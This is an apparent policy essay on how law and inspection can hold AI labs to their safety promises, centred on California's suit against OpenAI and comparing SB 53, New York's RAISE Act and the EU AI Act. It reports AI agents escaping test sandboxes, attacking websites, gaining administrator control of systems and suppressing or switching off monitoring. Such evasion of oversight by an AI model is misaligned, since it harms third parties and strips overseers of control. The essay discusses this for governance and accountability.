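American states banned businesses from deceiving the public long before anyone sold AI. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To show that a practice is fraudulent, the state only has to prove that a claim was likely to deceive people, not that the company meant to lie or that any particular customer believed the claim.

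The claim has to be specific enough to be false. A judge would probably treat OpenAI's statement that its main duty is to humanity as an expression of values. But a company that says it tests its models in sealed environments under constant supervision is making a factual claim that investigators can check.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used this law on 16 November 2026 to sue both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public with four kinds of assurance:

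- It had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage.
- It ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight.

The state alleges that OpenAI in fact removes safeguards from its models during training and experiments, and that in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. Removing safeguards isn't reckless in itself, since a lab can't measure what a model can do if the model keeps refusing. But it makes the sandbox and the monitoring far more important, and OpenAI allegedly overstated both.

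The complaint also accuses OpenAI of violating its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, says one of these is the Preparedness Framework, which calls for continuous monitoring. If so, the state is trying to enforce a voluntary document that no AI statute requires. Deception law makes this possible because it prohibits telling the public one thing and doing another.

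### Eighty losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but others allegedly included access to non-public data on Australian government websites and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level control of critical OpenAI systems.

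Without the investigation, the public might not have learned the number. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 30 September, but the state still doesn't have what it asked for. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A judge can now settle that dispute by ordering the company to hand over documents, a considerable advantage over a voluntary audit.

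### The nuisance claim

Bonta's other claim is that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. His office argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such testing.

California governments have used nuisance law against large industries before. In 2000 several began suing companies that had sold lead paint for homes, and in 2019 the last three defendants agreed to pay $305 million. The law is flexible enough to cover a new danger, but the paint case took 19 years, and in 2021 an Orange County judge rejected a similar claim against opioid makers. Bonta also has to persuade the court that a risk to nearly everyone counts as a nuisance, even though the agents are known to have entered only a limited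 number of systems.

The nuisance claim is still valuable because it doesn't depend on OpenAI having promised anything. A lab that said nothing about safety could face the same claim if it let its agents attack the same targets.

### What the state could win

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted only 80 losses of control as violations and held both OpenAI entities liable for each, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI.

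The total could be much larger if the court counted a separate violation for each person a misleading statement reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set only $1,250 per violation, but each misleading leaflet or similar communication counted separately, for a total of about 240,000 violations. If a judge found that OpenAI had deceived a million Californians once each, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

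Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants an injunction ordering the company to change how it works. The injunction matters most for preventing a catastrophe, because a judge could order OpenAI to monitor every test continuously. If the company then failed to do so, it would be defying a court and not just revising a policy.

In Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major lab had found, and that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. The comparison with other labs is a poor answer to the deception claim, because it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's own statements were true, but it is more relevant to the nuisance claim, since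 a judge weighing whether conduct was reasonable may look at industry practice. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but he has sued only OpenAI over these incidents.

The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta repeated his allegations in a newsletter on 22 November, but no court has ruled on either claim. A contested case of this size could easily last for years, and OpenAI will train many more models in that time.

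### The advantage of promising less

Suppose one lab promises to monitor all of its agents and manages to monitor 95% of them. A second lab promises nothing and monitors 40%. The first lab is much safer, but only it has made a false statement. If labs could be sued only for deception, lawyers at both would advise against making such a promise.

Labs also take a legal risk when they disclose safety problems. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. It also cites a study the company published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Lawyers at every lab will have noticed that these publications were useful to Bonta's case.

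The lawsuit still makes sense, because safety promises would be worthless to the public if companies could say anything they liked. But deception law works much better when companies also have a duty to make and publish certain promises, so that they can't simply stay silent. A court could also impose a smaller penalty on a company that discloses promptly.

The state's own position is also slightly awkward, because its budget benefits from the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued anyway, but a future attorney general may be less willing to upset these companies.

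### Other plaintiffs

Four days before Bonta filed, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under the same California law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for the nonprofits, relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly, and a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning is a good reason not to rely on fines and damages alone, since no company could pay for a harm that large.

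The nonprofits ask only for an injunction. They have to show that they lost money or property because of the labs' conduct, a condition that doesn't apply to the attorney general. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that an organization can meet the condition by diverting staff time to respond to a threat to its mission. But the need to prove a loss will still keep many worried citizens out of court.

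Other states have used similar laws against more familiar harms. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes suits that eight more attorneys general each filed on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. These cases concern the finished chatbot, not escaped agents, but a ruling in either kind of case on what OpenAI may say about safety would help plaintiffs in the other.

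The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive practices, has its own inquiry into the leading labs. It generally can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it usually negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it. An FTC order could turn a lab's vague assurance about monitoring into a precise legal duty, but the lab usually wouldn't pay much unless it was caught a second time.

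### California makes labs publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires some AI developers to make safety commitments. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers of equally large models have lighter duties.

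A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles the risk that a model used inside the company will escape oversight. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

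The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public doesn't see these reports, though from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized annual summary. This secrecy partly solves the problem of candour, because a company can report an embarrassing event without revealing it to potential plaintiffs.

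The whistleblower rules give the state another source of information. A company must give anyone who uses its anonymous channel monthly updates on its investigation, and it must tell its directors about reports at least quarterly. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. According to KPBS, Bonta's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety, which suggests why these rules are needed.

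Only the attorney general can seek penalties for developers' violations, up to $1 million each. A lab with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. If following its framework meant a delay that cost $100 million, even the certainty of a fine wouldn't make the delay financially worthwhile, though the bad publicity might.

### What stops a company from writing a weak framework?

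SB 53 lists the subjects a company's framework must cover but doesn't specify how safe the company has to be. One lab could promise to withhold any model that gives a novice real help with a pathogen, while another could promise only to "consider appropriate measures" in that case. Both would have addressed the subject, but the second promise is so vague that it would be almost impossible to break.

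Companies also face some weaker pressures. A company must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. Journalists, customers and rivals can compare frameworks. A lab can still weaken its rules in the week before a launch, but it has to explain the change publicly soon afterwards.

SB 53 clearly binds a company only to its official framework, so a lab can also avoid the law by keeping its most impressive promises in a separate document, as OpenAI could with its Preparedness Framework. Deception law covers both documents, which is one reason California needs it as well.

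A specific promise in the official framework can cause a company trouble. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 when it released its latest models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but had not. The same complaint about the 2018 Charter would have had no legal force. This is only an accusation, and Bonta didn't bring his November case under SB 53, but an outside group could check a public promise against the company's website and name a possible breach within days of a release.

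California could fix the problem of weak frameworks by setting minimum standards, either in the statute or through an agency that can update them. An agency is probably the better choice, because new thresholds would need frequent revision. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says that how California puts SB 53 into practice will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. This is plausible because the labs are unlikely to run a separate safety process for each state.

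### Why the July attack fell outside the law

The first major escape by AI agents in California showed a gap in the state's new law, SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake.

Most of the problem comes from how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether each of those conditions was met. The reporting rule mostly applies only after someone has been hurt, although near misses are often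 the best warning of a disaster, which is why airlines report them.

Even a wider definition would have left a gap, because the 15 days begin only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI didn't realize that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. A short deadline doesn't help much if the company isn't watching closely enough to notice an incident, so lawmakers would also need to require monitoring.

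In August OpenAI asked for amendments to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Governor Gavin Newsom later signed two bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The same report mentions President Trump's 2025 order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. A president can't repeal a state statute by executive order, but Congress could override SB 53, leaving the labs bound by whatever replaced it, if anything did.

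### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53. Both require large developers to publish safety rules and follow them. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers, so that officials who work on AI full time will read the reports.

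The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was tougher than California's law. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban out of the bill before signing it. That left the law with the same weakness as California's, because the state cannot use it to punish a company that releases a dangerous model while following its own rules.

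### Europe's duties apply without a promise

The European Union's AI Act does set that kind of duty. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and has stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It has no revenue test, so it also covers a small company with a very large model.

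Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also secure the models and report serious incidents without undue delay. Because the Act imposes these duties, a company can't escape them by publishing a vaguer policy.

But the Act doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary but gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It calls for a written framework, a report on each model and, in many cases, independent outside assessment. Signatories have as little as two days to report the most serious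 incidents.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. If the Code had been an American pledge, Meta would have had no further obligation. In Europe, it still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Under the Code, each company still chooses its own risk levels and explains why they are acceptable, but the Commission can reject the explanation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents, testing a model itself or through experts it appoints, and requiring a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

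| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | AI Act, European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main size test | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California's | 10^25 operations |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; from two days under the Code |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
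| Power to take a model off the market | No | No | Yes |

For a lab with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine of 3% is $1.5 billion. If a delay would cost the lab $100 million, the expected European fine is larger than that cost when the lab thinks it has more than a 1 in 15 chance of paying the maximum. The Californian fine would be smaller than the cost of the delay even if the lab were certain to pay it.

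The Commission's powers were only four months old at the start of December, so how well they deter labs is still mostly a prediction. Four months would have been very quick for a contested fine. Under another recent technology law, the Digital Markets Act, the Commission opened its first cases against Apple and Meta in March 2024 and fined them 13 months later. The Commission could demand documents much sooner, which may help safety more than a late fine.

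The largest gap in Europe's Act is work inside the lab, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission holds that duties to manage systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run, but a company could argue that they don't cover an experimental model it never sells in Europe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models in an American test. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, so it would not have settled the Pentagon disputes.

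Political pressure is another limit. A company might withhold its best model from Europe rather than accept a condition, and European businesses would then complain to their own governments. The Commission can probably resist this pressure if one lab does it, but resisting would be much harder if several American labs did the same with Washington's support.

### Testing by governments

Inspection can support any of these laws. How much it helps depends on what inspectors can see, who pays them, whether they can publish their findings, and whether anyone can stop the company based on those findings.

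The public pays government testers, so they don't depend on the labs for money. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models from several labs, sometimes with the safeguards turned off. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give the Commerce Department's AI institute access to major models before and after release. Governments also have knowledge that private testers lack. Much of what a tester would need to know about nuclear weapons is secret, which is why Anthropic worked with the American nuclear weapons agency on a classifier for nuclear questions.

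These arrangements began as voluntary agreements, and the British institute has no legal power to demand a model or delay its release. If its testers found something terrible, they could warn the company and ministers, who would probably listen. But a lab that disliked the testers' questions could stop inviting them, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

A government isn't always a neutral tester. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon counted a model's safety refusals against the company. A testing agency would be more trustworthy if it didn't buy AI for the armed forces and if it published its methods, so that outsiders could see whether it was measuring how dangerous a model is or how obedient it is.

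### Auditors, and who should pay them

Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An auditor compares what a company does with a written standard, so the choice of standard matters. Auditors who check a lab only against its own framework will catch a lab that breaks a strong promise but approve one that keeps a weak promise. Auditors who use an outside standard can catch both, but the field doesn't yet have many that are precise enough.

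Without California's registry of auditors, a lab could call almost any consultant an independent auditor. A registry can screen out people who lack the skills or have close ties to the lab. It helps much less if labs can choose whichever registered auditor asks the easiest questions.

The best evidence on this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

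Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, presumably because their owners could no longer count on a favorable report.

AI audits are harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and there aren't hundreds of leading labs to which auditors could be assigned at random. Rechecking also works less well when two experts can honestly disagree about a model's abilities. But the main lesson should still apply, because the conflict of interest is the same. Illinois could collect a fee from every large developer and let a public body choose the auditors. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditors, which is much closer to Gujarat's old system.

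### Evaluators who work inside the lab

An auditor who visits once a year can miss a test that goes wrong over a weekend. An embedded evaluator works inside a lab all year, with access close to an employee's, and can ask an engineer about a strange log entry on the day it appears. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Researchers complained that the access OpenAI announced in November fell short of Altman's promise. The Accord doesn't require Google, Meta or xAI to let evaluators work inside the company.

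The main advantage of embedding outside evaluators in an AI company is access, so narrow access defeats much of the purpose. An embedded evaluator who can read only finished safety reports has little more access than an ordinary auditor. To check a claim about monitoring, the evaluator needs the raw records of what agents did and which alerts the company dismissed. To find out about unreported losses of control, the evaluator also needs to talk to staff without a manager present.

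OpenAI already pays other outside assessors and approves what they publish. The same terms for embedded evaluators would protect legitimate secrets but also let OpenAI control what the public learns. A better rule would give the company a fixed time to remove specific security details, while letting the evaluator publish its conclusion and disclose that something had been removed.

Companies are unlikely to give outsiders a veto over training or release. There is also a reasonable case against one, because an unelected evaluator could be wrong or biased towards a competitor. Amodei's proposal for a federal law leaves the power to block a model with the government. Evaluators without a veto can still be powerful if they must tell a regulator about serious faults and the regulator can act. Evaluators who can report only to the company's board depend on the directors to listen.

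American nuclear power has a well-tested version of this arrangement. For decades the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at each operating plant, and they can go almost anywhere without notice. Plant owners pay fees that cover most of the commission's budget, but they don't choose the inspectors or set their pay. The commission publishes inspection reports and can order a plant to shut down. It has moved inspectors to other sites after several years, because people who work together tend to become friends and forgive each other's mistakes.

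Adding a handful of vetted inspectors would increase an AI lab's risk of a leak only slightly, because each lab already trusts its secrets to a large staff, some of whom will later work for competitors. Labs would object that their secrets are worth more to a thief than a power plant's maintenance records, which is a good reason for background checks and for having evaluators work only on the company's own computers.

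### How the mechanisms compare

The scores below are a rough judgment of how well each mechanism, in its present form, makes up for the five weaknesses of self-governance. A mechanism scores 2 if it does this well, 1 if it does so partly and 0 if it hardly does so at all.

| Mechanism | Harm falls on others | Competition | Verification | Revision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | 1: penalties can be large, but come late | 0: a lab that promises less risks less | 1: subpoenas and court orders, after a long fight | 0: a lab can drop a promise for the future | 1: any company selling in the state, if it makes a checkable claim |
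| Publish-and-comply laws (SB 53, RAISE Act) | 0: fines are tiny for a large lab | 1: all large labs must publish, but each sets its own level | 1: reports and whistleblowers, without routine inspection | 1: a lab can change its rules but must explain why | 1: large developers only |
| Direct duties (EU AI Act) | 2: fines of up to 3% of revenue, and withdrawal from the market | 1: the same duties for rivals, but only in Europe | 2: the Commission can demand documents and test models | 1: a lab can't change the Act but proposes its own risk levels | 1: small labs too, but perhaps not unreleased models |
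| Independent inspection | 0: no penalty unless a regulator acts on the findings | 1: labs can trust each other more if all admit inspectors | 1: potentially the best, but labs still control most access | 1: inspectors can expose a weakened rule but not forbid it | 0: mostly voluntary until Illinois's audits begin in 2028 |
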